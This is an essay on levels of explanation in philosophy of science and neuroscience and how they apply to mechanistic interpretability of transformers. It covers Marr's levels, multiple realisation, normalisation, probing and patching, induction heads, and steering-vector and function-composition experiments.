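# Levels of explanation in science and in neural networks: computational primitives, mechanisms and the feed-forward layer

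## What a level of explanation is, and the parts of a transformer

A level of explanation is a way of describing a complex system that answers one kind of question about it and leaves others aside. For example, a physiologist might explain why a driver braked by describing nerves and muscles, while a passenger might mention the red light, and both can be right. Philosophers of science disagree about whether one such explanation is more basic than the rest, whether each needs the others, and what would make one better than another.

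Researchers who study artificial neural networks have the same disagreement. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which are set by a training procedure rather than chosen by a programmer. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers take trained networks apart to find out how they work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview of the field, traces its roots to the philosophical study of mechanisms and compares the work to how scientists study physical systems.

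Much of the vocabulary comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. Marr (1982) introduced his scheme in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, by explaining a supermarket cash register in three ways.

### One cash register, explained three times

Marr starts from the fact that the register adds, and asks what addition is and why a shop would use it. Addition maps two numbers to one, so 3 and 4 give 7. The order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the sum. Adding zero leaves a number unchanged, and every number has an inverse that cancels it, as −4 cancels 4. These facts hold whether the numbers are in Arabic, Roman or binary notation, and however the machine computes the sum.

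The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing along with a loaf should cost the same as the loaf. The bill should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether a customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Anyone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should have spent nothing. These rules match the properties of addition one for one (zero, order, grouping and inverses), and Marr says it is a mathematical theorem that they define addition.

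As algebra, these conditions do not quite single out addition. Arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, also has a zero, ignores order and grouping, and gives every number an inverse. To rule it out, we need a further fact about shops, that thirteen items at a dollar each should cost thirteen dollars and not one. This correction does not undermine Marr's argument, but it shows how exact a description of "what the system computes" has to be to exclude similar operations. The example is also relevant to neural networks, since interpretability researchers have trained small ones to do clock arithmetic.

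To explain how the register adds, Marr needs a representation and an algorithm. A representation is a formal system for making certain information explicit, and an algorithm is a series of steps that works on the representation. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Arabic numerals make it easy to recognize a power of ten, binary numerals make it easy to recognize a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. The usual algorithm for Arabic numerals starts at the right and carries. To add 37 and 48, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8, for a total of 85. Other algorithms would also reach 85, but one might be faster and another might better tolerate small errors in its input. Marr notes that the pocket calculators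 of his day mostly worked directly in decimal while general-purpose computers converted to binary and back, so two machines could print the same total after different steps.

The remaining explanation concerns the parts that carry out the steps, which in an electronic register are wires and transistors. A child adding from right to left with a pencil may follow the same algorithm with different equipment. Marr also gives the example of a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, which plays noughts and crosses by a standard algorithm that cannot lose. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases where different underlying parts carry out the same function or algorithm.

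The *computational level* describes what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The *algorithmic level* describes the representations and steps the system uses to compute it. The *implementation level* describes the parts that carry out those steps, physically or numerically. Other writers use different names for the levels. *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), an article that describes the scheme as promising but misleading, lists Zenon Pylyshyn's "semantic, syntactic and physical" and the textbook trio "content, form and medium".

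Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled. Hardware influences the choice of algorithm. Connections are easier to add in a brain, where nerve fibres grow in three dimensions, than on a circuit board, so circuit boards favour doing things one after another. But each level still leaves a wide choice, and some phenomena can be explained with only one or two levels. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb is mostly a matter of physical mechanism. But when a drawing of a wire cube seems to flip between two orientations, even a good account of the neurons involved would satisfy hardly anyone unless it mentioned the two possible cubes.

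The number of levels can vary. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has four rather than three, with "mechanisms" between the algorithm and the hardware. This extra level is useful for neural networks.

### Three things people mean by "level"

The word "level" is confusing because scientists use it for several unrelated orderings. The philosopher Carl Craver has done the most to distinguish them. In *Levels* (2015), he suggests asking, whenever someone talks about levels, which items are being ranked, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. Three uses of the word matter for neural networks.

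Marr's levels are kinds of question, and all three descriptions apply to the whole cash register. Craver notes that the algorithm is not inside the computation the way a drawer is inside the register, nor is it a stage of the computation.

A level can also be a position in an ordering of parts and wholes, which Craver uses as the basis for a theory of mechanisms. The register contains an adding circuit, which contains transistors, so each transistor is at a lower level than the circuit it helps operate. This ordering is distinct from Marr's, since one can ask what the adding circuit computes, by which steps and with which parts, and then ask the same questions about a single transistor.

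A level can also be a degree of detail. "Add the columns from the right and carry" and a complete log of every digit the machine handles are both answers to the same question about the same object, but the first is less detailed.

People confuse these orderings because they tend to shift together in practice. Marr gives the example of gas in a bottle, where physicists describe temperature, pressure and density without writing an equation for each particle. Going from pressure to particles both adds detail and moves from a whole to its parts. Someone who objects that a single neuron is "too low a level" to explain a network's answer could mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each: that a neuron is too small a part, that its exact behaviour is needless detail, or that no fact about parts can answer a question about purpose.

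A *layer* of a neural network is a stage of processing, not a level in any of these senses, although people speak of "higher layers". Craver gives an equivalent from the visual system, where signals pass from the retina to a relay station in the brain and on to the visual cortex, and earlier stages cause what happens in later ones. Layer 10 of a network likewise feeds layer 11. Layer 11 does not consist of layer 10, and layer 10 is neither a more detailed description of layer 11 nor an answer to a different question about it. In the part-whole order, both layers are parts of the network.

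### The parts of a transformer

The large language models behind chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are mostly *transformers*, a type of neural network. The smallest working unit in many networks is the *neuron*. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. With weights of 0.5 and −3, the inputs 8 and 1 give 4 − 3 = 1, so the activation is 1. The inputs 2 and 1 give 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. Researchers also use "activation" loosely for any intermediate number the network computes.

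A transformer language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and is trained to predict the next one. The training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Suppose the input is "The capital of France is". The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector then travels through the network, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call the running vector at each token position the *residual stream*. At any depth it is just a sum:

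$$x = x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + \dots$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the feed-forward layer in block $k$. (Real models also rescale the stream before each layer, a step that can mostly be ignored.) GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 such blocks.

*Attention* moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. For the position of "is", each head computes a set of proportions over that position and the earlier ones, mixes their residual streams in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at "is". In symbols, the output of one head at position $i$ is

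$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where the proportions $A_{ij}$ settle which positions the information comes from, and the two weight matrices settle what information gets across and in what form. Attention is the only component that connects positions. If the last position is to yield "Paris", something about "France" has to arrive there through an attention head.

The *feed-forward layer*, which many papers call the MLP layer, handles each position separately. It applies one weight matrix, a non-linearity, and a second weight matrix:

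$$m(x) = W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, x)$$

Each row of $W_{in}$ holds the input weights of one hidden neuron. The matching column of $W_{out}$ holds its output weights, a vector that is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the residual stream. Some researchers therefore describe the layer as a key-value memory, though these keys and values are different from the ones in attention.

After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. To show what the layers contribute, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with none. Such a model computes the scores from the current token alone, so at best it learns which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

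Two features of this design make transformers hard to analyze. First, the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-block model, the stream is already carrying the results of a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Second, there is no reason to expect any individual number in the stream to mean something, because if you rotate the whole stream and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Feed-forward neurons each have a non-linearity applied to them separately, which gives some reason to study them one by one. Still, Elhage and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of most of their analysis and said they had had much less success in understanding them. This difficulty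 is part of why the feed-forward layer is a good test for theories of explanation.

### Where Marr's levels fall in a network

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to such models directly.

| Level | Cash register (Marr) | Language model (Ku and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Addition, because of what shoppers expect of a bill | Predicting the next token, the task that training sets |
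| Algorithmic | Arabic numerals; add from the right and carry | The representations and processes that approximate a solution |
| Implementation | Wires and transistors | Weights and artificial neurons |

The top row can explain behaviour without anyone examining the network's internals. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an older model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, but a system trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct output is a common piece of text, and "30" is presumably more common than "29". The link to word frequency is an inference here, but the explanation takes the form Marr described, since it predicts the behaviour from the task.

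The bottom row, implementation, is less settled. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, define it as how a system works "physically or in software". As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, they were mainly analysing learning. In one of their cases, the algorithm is the procedure that trains the network, and the implementation includes the choice of architecture and optimiser. This is a good use of Marr's levels, but it explains how a network is produced. Explaining how the finished network gets from "France" to "Paris" requires applying the levels to the trained model, with the weights and neurons at the implementation level.

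The same weights give the same answers on different chips, apart from rounding differences, so the chips realise the network much as transistors or Tinkertoys realise an algorithm. In Marr's 1976 scheme, the weights can be classed as mechanism and the chips as hardware, but his later scheme combines these into one level. Interpretability research almost never examines the hardware below the weights.

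Ku and colleagues also warn that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. An engineer can write down the carrying rule before anyone builds the circuit. With a trained network, no one wrote the rule first, and until someone extracts it, the weights are the only statement of the steps.

### Probing, ablation and patching

To get from weights and activations to a claim about steps, researchers rely on three basic tests.

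*Probing* tests whether a quantity can be read off the activations. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at some place, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict a property from them, such as whether the country in the sentence is in Europe. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise. In the cash register, a voltage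 that drives the receipt printer would reveal the total but play no part in computing it.

*Ablation* removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures how the network's answers change. Because ablation is an intervention, a deliberate change to one thing made to see what else changes, it can show that the behaviour depends on the component, which probing cannot. It does not show what the component does. If cutting a wire in the register makes the totals wrong, the wire might have transmitted the carried digit or only supplied power.

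Ablation can also mislead about how much a component matters. Rushing and Nanda, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that after an attention head is removed, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Removing a component that normally does a lot may therefore have only a small effect. Birdsong research shows that the effect can also overstate a component's role. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The sudden silencing seems to have upset circuits downstream, so the immediate effect was weaker evidence of the region's own function than it appeared.

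*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, an experimenter runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of France is" and swaps in the saved activation at one chosen place. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that place carries something that distinguishes the two sentences and that later layers use. This could be the country, the capital, the language people speak there, or a mixture. Patching is more specific than ablation, because the replacement is a value the network actually produces and the experimenter can predict which way the answer should move. But Hu and colleagues note that the result can vary with how the experimenter makes the second input (swapping one country for another, or adding random noise) and how they score the output.

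Hu and colleagues draw a general distinction between causal relevance and causal role. Ablation and patching establish relevance fairly directly. To establish a role, a researcher has to state before testing which operation the component performs, and derive from that where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. The tests don't supply this hypothesis. Marr saw this difficulty in ordinary computers, where recording from single elements is unlikely to reveal what a given element is doing.

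### Every weight is known

A neural network is in one respect an ideal object of study, because a researcher with the files can inspect every weight, record every activation, and change any number and run the model again. No neuroscientist can do this with a brain. Anyone with the weights can also predict the network's behaviour perfectly, in the sense that they can run it on a given input and compute the scores.

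Yet few people would say they understand a network because they have a copy of it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Their example is a small transformer that learned to do clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked out this method only afterwards, even though they could see every number in the network the whole time.

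Sharkey and colleagues count knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding if it lets people predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach practical goals such as controlling it. On a strict reading, the weights alone already meet the prediction criterion, so the definition also needs a condition on how the prediction is made. Marr had a related complaint about early artificial intelligence, where running a program was often the only way to tell whether it would handle a case. He thought the remedy lay at the computational level. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since we have to understand aerodynamics before we can make sense of feathers.

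It is an open question whether trained networks can be explained at a higher level than their weights, in the way aerodynamics explains flight. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as a largely qualitative field that relies on human judgement and is guided by the belief that networks can be described in terms humans understand. Even researchers who share this belief disagree about what an explanation should add to a complete list of weights. It might be a small set of basic operations that recur across tasks, an account of how organised parts produce the behaviour, or a simpler model that responds to interventions as the network does. The answer might also depend on what the person asking wants to do with the explanation.

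## Explaining by basic operations, whatever carries them out

An explanation could supplement a complete list of a network's weights with a short list of basic operations and the order in which the network applies them. A *computational primitive* is a basic operation that a system reuses across tasks and combines into longer computations. Adding two single digits is a primitive for a cash register that adds by carrying. The register uses it to add 37 and 48, to total twenty prices, and to charge for thirteen loaves by adding one price thirteen times. People who favour this kind of explanation think that once we know the operations and their order, it matters little whether transistors, nerve cells or artificial neurons carry them out.

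### The argument from multiple realisation

In the 1960s, some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H2O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts that Hilary Putnam objected in 1967, pointing to the wide variety of animals that seem to share mental states such as pain. Mammals have a cortex and reptiles do not, so, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, nobody should expect mental states and brain states to match one-to-one as water and H2O do. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added in 1972 that neurons can change what they do over time, and that artificial intelligence was likely. A more radical version of the claim is that a single creature realises the same mental state in different ways at different times.

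Fodor turned this into an argument about science in general in *Special Sciences* (1974). One of his examples was money:

1. Economics contains generalisations about money that explain and predict what people do. Gresham's law, for instance, has people spending debased coins and hoarding sound ones.
2. Coins, banknotes, strings of shells and cheques can all serve as money, and they share no physical property that matters to the generalisation.
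3. To reduce the generalisation to physics, one would have to replace "money" with a physical kind, meaning a category that the laws of physics use.
4. "Coin or banknote or shell or cheque or ..." is a list rather than a physical kind, and no law of physics covers everything on it.
5. So physics cannot take over the explanation, even though every single payment is a physical event.

Philosophers call a science *autonomous* if its explanations do not need support from a lower-level science. Fodor's argument gives a reason to think that some sciences are autonomous, but little idea of what their explanations contain. Robert Cummins described such explanations in *Functional Analysis* (1975). To explain a capacity, such as the capacity to multiply 37 by 48, we list simpler capacities and show that anything which exercises them in the right order will have the original one. Multiplying by one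 digit at a time gives 37 × 8 = 296 and 37 × 40 = 1480, and adding these gives 1776. The explanation is more valuable when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and when the original depends more on how they are organised. They need not belong to separate parts, since one person with a pencil can do all of them, so someone can work out and check the analysis before knowing what the parts are. But Cummins thought the analysis has to end at capacities simple enough to explain by what the thing is made of.

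The best-known objection to multiple realisation is a dilemma from Lawrence Shapiro (2000). If two devices do the same job but differ in the properties that causally matter to it, they are different kinds of device, so no single kind has two realisations. If they differ only in other properties, like a red cash register and a blue one, they are not different realisations. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) similarly complained that people describe pain coarsely enough to find it in an octopus, but describe brains finely enough to find them all different. The mismatch may go away if pain and brains are described in equal detail.

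I don't think a defender can answer Shapiro with the examples of money or pain, because it is too unclear what the shared kind predicts. Neuroscience has a better answer, an operation that we can state exactly and measure in several systems, with evidence that different mechanisms carry it out.

### Normalisation: one equation, several circuits

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to a bar at one particular orientation. On their account, such a cell adds up its inputs. A cell that prefers vertical bars should therefore not care if an experimenter lays a horizontal bar on top of the vertical one, but in fact its response drops considerably. David Heeger explained this in 1992 with a model in which neighbouring cells hold each other back. In the form that Matteo Carandini and Heeger used in *Normalization as a Canonical Neural Computation*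 (2012), the response of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{D_i^n}{s^n + \sum_j D_j^n}$$

where $D_i$ is the input that drives the neuron, the sum runs over a pool of neurons that includes it, $n$ sets how steeply the response rises, and $s$ sets the input strength at which it starts to level off.

Take two neurons with inputs $D = (3, 4)$, and let $n = 2$ and $s = 5$. The denominator is 25 + 9 + 16 = 50, so the responses are 9/50 = 0.18 and 16/50 = 0.32. Now double both inputs, as a higher-contrast image might. The denominator becomes 25 + 36 + 64 = 125, and the responses become 36/125 = 0.288 and 64/125 = 0.512. Squaring alone would have made each response four times as large, but here they grow by a factor of 1.6. The ratio between them is 9 to 16 in both cases, since both neurons have the same denominator and it cancels:

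$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \left(\frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)^n$$

So the pair keeps its information about which orientation is stronger as the contrast changes, and the two responses never add up to more than 1. The equation also gives the puzzling result with the bars. When only the first neuron's bar is present, $D = (3, 0)$ and the neuron's response is 9/34, or about 0.26. Adding the other bar lowers its response to 0.18, though its own input is still 3.

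Carandini and Heeger reviewed evidence that the same normalisation equation fits smell in invertebrates, retinal cells, the auditory cortex, visual attention and the combining of information from different senses. They called normalisation a *canonical neural computation*, a standard operation that the brain applies in many places. Their other examples include linear filtering and thresholding.

The mechanism proposed in 1994 was shunting inhibition, where neighbouring cells in effect make a neuron's membrane leakier. If normalisation works this way, a drug that blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA should abolish the effect of the second bar, but it didn't. This result counted against the proposed mechanism, but the equation still fitted the responses. By 2012 there was good evidence that different circuits normalise in different ways, some by shunting inhibition and others by weakening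 synapses or by changing how strongly a neuron amplifies its input. This is much better evidence for multiple realisation than Putnam's animals, because researchers measured both the shared operation and some of the differences in how circuits carry it out.

Attention heads in a transformer use a close variant of this equation. To get the proportions $A_{ij}$, a head raises $e$ to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This is normalisation with an exponential in place of the power function and no constant $s$.

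### Does the equation explain anything?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that such models explain without describing a mechanism. She asks why so many neural systems behave as the normalisation equation describes. An account of one circuit can't answer this, because other circuits work differently, and adding detail about each one obscures what they have in common. The circuits share a computation and a reason to perform it. Neighbouring points in a natural image are easy to predict from one another, so neurons that simply encoded each point would send mostly redundant signals. Simulations by Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli (2001) showed that normalisation makes the responses of neurons in early vision and hearing more independent, so that together they carry more information.

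Chirimuuta thinks an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different, a test that many defenders of mechanisms also accept. Her explanation passes this test because it implies that another form of normalisation would work better if the statistics of natural images were different. There is evidence that visual neurons adjust in this way even over short periods.

Her other example, the Gabor function, has even less to do with parts. The function is a wave that fades out towards its edges, and it describes the patch of the visual field to which a cell in the visual cortex responds. None of its terms stands for anything in the cell. But it gives the best possible compromise between registering where a pattern is and how finely striped it is. If the brain only needed to locate things, we would expect patches of a different shape.

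David Kaplan replied in *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* (2017) that this argument misunderstands how much a mechanistic explanation can cover. His example, summarised in Dewhurst's (2018) review of *Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science*, is how birds and mammals locate sounds. Both compare the times at which a sound reaches the two ears. In barn owls, nerve fibres of graded length delay the signals by different amounts, and the cell where the signals arrive together indicates the direction. Mammals seem to compare the overall activity of two large groups of cells instead. Scientists understand both mechanisms fairly well, and a model of either one can meet Kaplan's requirement that the model's variables match parts and activities of the mechanism. The same computation can therefore have a mechanistic explanation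 in each case, even though the mechanisms differ.

I think Kaplan is right about how an owl finds a mouse, but Chirimuuta is asking why unrelated systems converge on one operation. Explaining how each of two circuits works doesn't explain why both perform the same operation. Her own answer, that normalisation is widespread because it is useful, also has a weakness. Neuroscientists have proposed many benefits of normalisation, including greater sensitivity, sharper tuning, picking out the strongest signal and removing redundancy, and they don't think the benefit is the same everywhere. If it isn't, her answer may combine a dozen separate explanations, and the reasons for normalisation would vary as much as the mechanisms do.

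Frances Egan, writing in the same volume as Kaplan, takes a position close to Chirimuuta's. She argues that recognising a well-understood mathematical function in a system's behaviour explains something even if none of the function's terms corresponds to a neural component. Dewhurst thinks she and Kaplan could both be right, since he could accept other kinds of explanation and she could accept that some of her models also fit a mechanism. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a defence of the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, is more sceptical. It accepts computational models as tools for studying the brain but doubts that brains literally compute. Chirimuuta has moved somewhat in this direction. According to a review of her 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted*, she now thinks that each research framework makes its own simplified brain to study, and that the frameworks do not all converge on a "real"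 brain.

Part of this doubt does not apply to an artificial network, because its designers built it to multiply and add. But the doubt still applies when someone claims that the network also performs a higher-level operation, such as "find the nearest city".

In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean proposed a way to connect psychological and physiological explanations. They doubted that one circuit, repeated across the cortex, could account for everything the cortex does, and suggested looking for a varied set of primitives, like the instructions built into a microprocessor. A psychologist could then explain a skill as a sequence of primitives, while a physiologist looked for the circuits that carry out each one. For gain control, the adjustment of a neuron's sensitivity, they listed normalisation as a candidate algorithm and shunting inhibition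 as one candidate circuit. They were mainly proposing a research programme, and offered the algorithms and circuits they listed as possibilities.

### A stock of operations for the transformer

In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav set out basic operations for transformers in a small programming language called RASP. Every variable in RASP holds one value for each token position. A program can compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as a feed-forward layer does, or move information between positions, as attention does. To move information, it uses `select`, which marks the positions whose "key" matches the current position's "query", and `aggregate`, which averages the values at the marked positions, or copies the value if there is only one.

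Suppose a text contains "Ana Ruiz met Bo and Ana", and we want a program that guesses "Ruiz" as the next token. Three lines are enough:

```
prev  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
match = select(prev, tokens, ==)
next  = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The opening line has each position look at the one before it and copy the token there:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
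| `tokens` | Ana | Ruiz | met | Bo | and | Ana |
| `prev` | none | Ana | Ruiz | met | Bo | and |

At position 5 the current token is "Ana". The program searches for a position where `prev` is "Ana", finds position 1, and copies its token, "Ruiz".

The search for a match can't start until `prev` has been computed, so the program needs two attention layers, one after the other. Weiss and colleagues used programs this way to work out how many layers and heads are enough for a task. A program proves only that a transformer could do the task by these steps, and experiments are needed to find out whether a trained one does.

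In this case trained models do something very similar. Elhage and colleagues found the steps in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied them in larger models. In the example, they run as follows:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token" head at position 1 attends to position 0. It adds to the residual stream at position 1 the information that the token before was "Ana".
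2. In a later layer, another head forms a query at position 5 from the current token, "Ana". Its keys contain what the previous-token head wrote, so position 1 matches.
3. This head, the *induction head*, therefore attends to position 1 and carries information about the token there, "Ruiz", to position 5.
4. The final matrix turns this information into a higher score for "Ruiz".

The procedure works on random sequences of tokens that the model has never seen together, so the model can't simply have memorised that "Ruiz" follows "Ana". A primitive should be reusable in this way. The procedure is more exact in RASP than in a trained model, where an attention head spreads its attention over several tokens and may match tokens that are only similar.

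RASP is much less informative about feed-forward layers. It lets them compute almost any function of the values at one position, so a RASP program doesn't show how the weights compute a given function or which functions training produces.

### Looking for primitives in a trained model

A large language model does not come with a list of its primitives. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such a list from models as they wrote out solutions to problems. They worked mainly with Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with further training for reasoning. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They also used competition mathematics, logic puzzles and finding routes through a graph.

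They recorded the residual stream at layer 17 for each token of the written solutions and sorted the resulting vectors into 50 clusters. A separate language model, GPT-4o, labelled each cluster after reading 50 sample tokens in context. One cluster went with choosing the nearest unvisited city, for example, and another with checks and corrections. To test the labels, the researchers turned each cluster into a single vector by averaging the outputs of 35 attention heads over its tokens. They then added this vector to the residual stream while Phi-4 solved new problems:

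$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at a given layer and token, $v$ is the vector for the supposed primitive, and $\alpha$ is the strength. If the label is right, Phi-4 should do more of what the label describes.

| Vector added | Share of nearest-neighbour paths | Number of paths tried | Point at which the first distance calculation appears | Verification words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
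| Nearest neighbour | +56.1% | +72.0% | 73.6% earlier | +104.3% |
| Generate path | +4.8% | +143.9% | 76.0% earlier | +25.0% |
| Compute distance | +22.2% | +36.5% | 86.5% earlier | +198.9% |
| Compare and verify (second cluster) | +29.5% | +48.4% | 64.9% earlier | +706.5% |

In each column, the vector with the relevant label has the largest effect, as the researchers predicted, but the side effects are also large. The nearest-neighbour vector makes Phi-4 try 72% more paths and write twice as many verification words, and every vector brings the first distance calculation forward by more than 60%. Each figure is also the best result over six layers and all the positive strengths tried, so it is larger than a typical injection would produce. I read the table as showing that the vectors differ in their main effects, not that each one switches on a single operation.

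I am also more confident in some columns than others. A vector could increase the number of verification words by making those words more likely, without any checking. I find it harder to see how that would produce more nearest-neighbour paths, because Phi-4 has to pick the right city each time.

A cleaner test used vectors from a different task, in which the model only had to name the first or last point of a path. Lippl and colleagues injected these vectors into Phi-4 while it was solving a travelling salesperson problem, just after it had mentioned a path. The "first point" vector made it mention that path's first point more often (p < 10⁻⁶), while the "last point" vector had no detectable effect on this (p = 0.74). Mentions of the last point showed the reverse pattern. At least in this test, each vector had a specific effect that carried over to a different task.

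If primitives are building blocks, it should also be possible to combine them. The team added a vector for recognising the end of a path to one for picking the larger of two rewards. With the sum, Meta's Llama-3-8B picked the end point with the higher reward almost as well as it did with worked examples in the prompt. The same method worked in only some of the other models the team tried. They suggest that different models may combine operations differently.

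The researchers chose to use fifty clusters, and a different number would have divided the solutions into larger or smaller primitives. Lippl and colleagues propose that a primitive should be an operation that an experimenter can cause by intervening. An experimenter can induce "go to the nearest city", but probably not "go to the nearest city, only when leaving the second one". This rule excludes some silly candidates, but it makes the list of primitives depend on how good our interventions are. A better technique might split today's primitives into smaller ones.

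### When the model skips a step

If a model can name a film's director and give that director's year of birth, we might expect it to do one and then the other when asked for the birth year of the film's director. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested this on 18 tasks of the form $g(f(x))$, where the answer to one question is the input to the next. The tasks included translating a word's antonym into Spanish, naming the capital of the country that contains a park, and doubling the sum of a number and 10.

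They first counted how often a model gets both steps right separately but fails the combination. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, this happened in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On a smaller set of four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. OpenAI's o4-mini, which can reason at length before it answers, failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. These models are old and the rates have presumably changed, but the finding about how models reach correct answers doesn't depend on the exact rates.

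To see how the model reached a correct answer, the two researchers used the logit lens. It applies the network's final matrix to the residual stream at each layer, as if the network had ended there, which gives a ranking of tokens. If the model works in two steps, the intermediate answer should rise in the ranking before the final one. This happened for Spanish antonyms, where the input "bogus" should lead first to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director rarely appeared in the ranking, even when the year was correct. Adding 10 before doubling and adding 100 before doubling also produced different intermediate rankings, although a programmer would treat them as the same task.

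Most individual examples clearly fit one route or the other, with the signal for the intermediate answer either very weak or strong in 82% of them. The route a model took was only weakly related to its accuracy on the task ($r^2 = 0.22$), so the direct route isn't simply a failure to do the task properly. The choice of route was much more closely related to how the model stores the words involved. The direct route was more common when a single fitted shift, the same for every film, would take the vector for the input close to the vector for the final answer ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks).

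The logit lens can miss information that the network stores in some other form, so failing to find the director with it doesn't prove that the network didn't represent the director. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second way of reading the activations, and interventions also supported those results. I think the main lesson is that a model's ability to perform two operations doesn't show that it used them, even on a task that we would describe as doing one and then the other.

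### The same algorithm in different heads

If operations matter more than parts, an algorithm should be able to stay the same while its parts change. Curt Tigges and colleagues looked for this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved at many points in training. One task was to finish sentences like "Ida and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". Earlier work on GPT-2 had found an algorithm for this task. Some attention heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others keep the last position from attending to "Tom", and others copy the remaining name.

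Tigges and colleagues found that particular attention heads sometimes stopped performing their function during training and other heads began performing it, while the algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm and the types of head also tended to recur in models of different sizes. The replacement of heads resembles the radical version of multiple realisation, in which one system does the same thing in different ways at different times.

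Shapiro could reply that a head that takes over the copying of names may do it just as its predecessor did, in which case only the location has changed. To show that the realisations differ, we would have to compare how the two heads do the job internally. The Pythia models also share a design and their training data, so they are more closely related than owls and mammals are.

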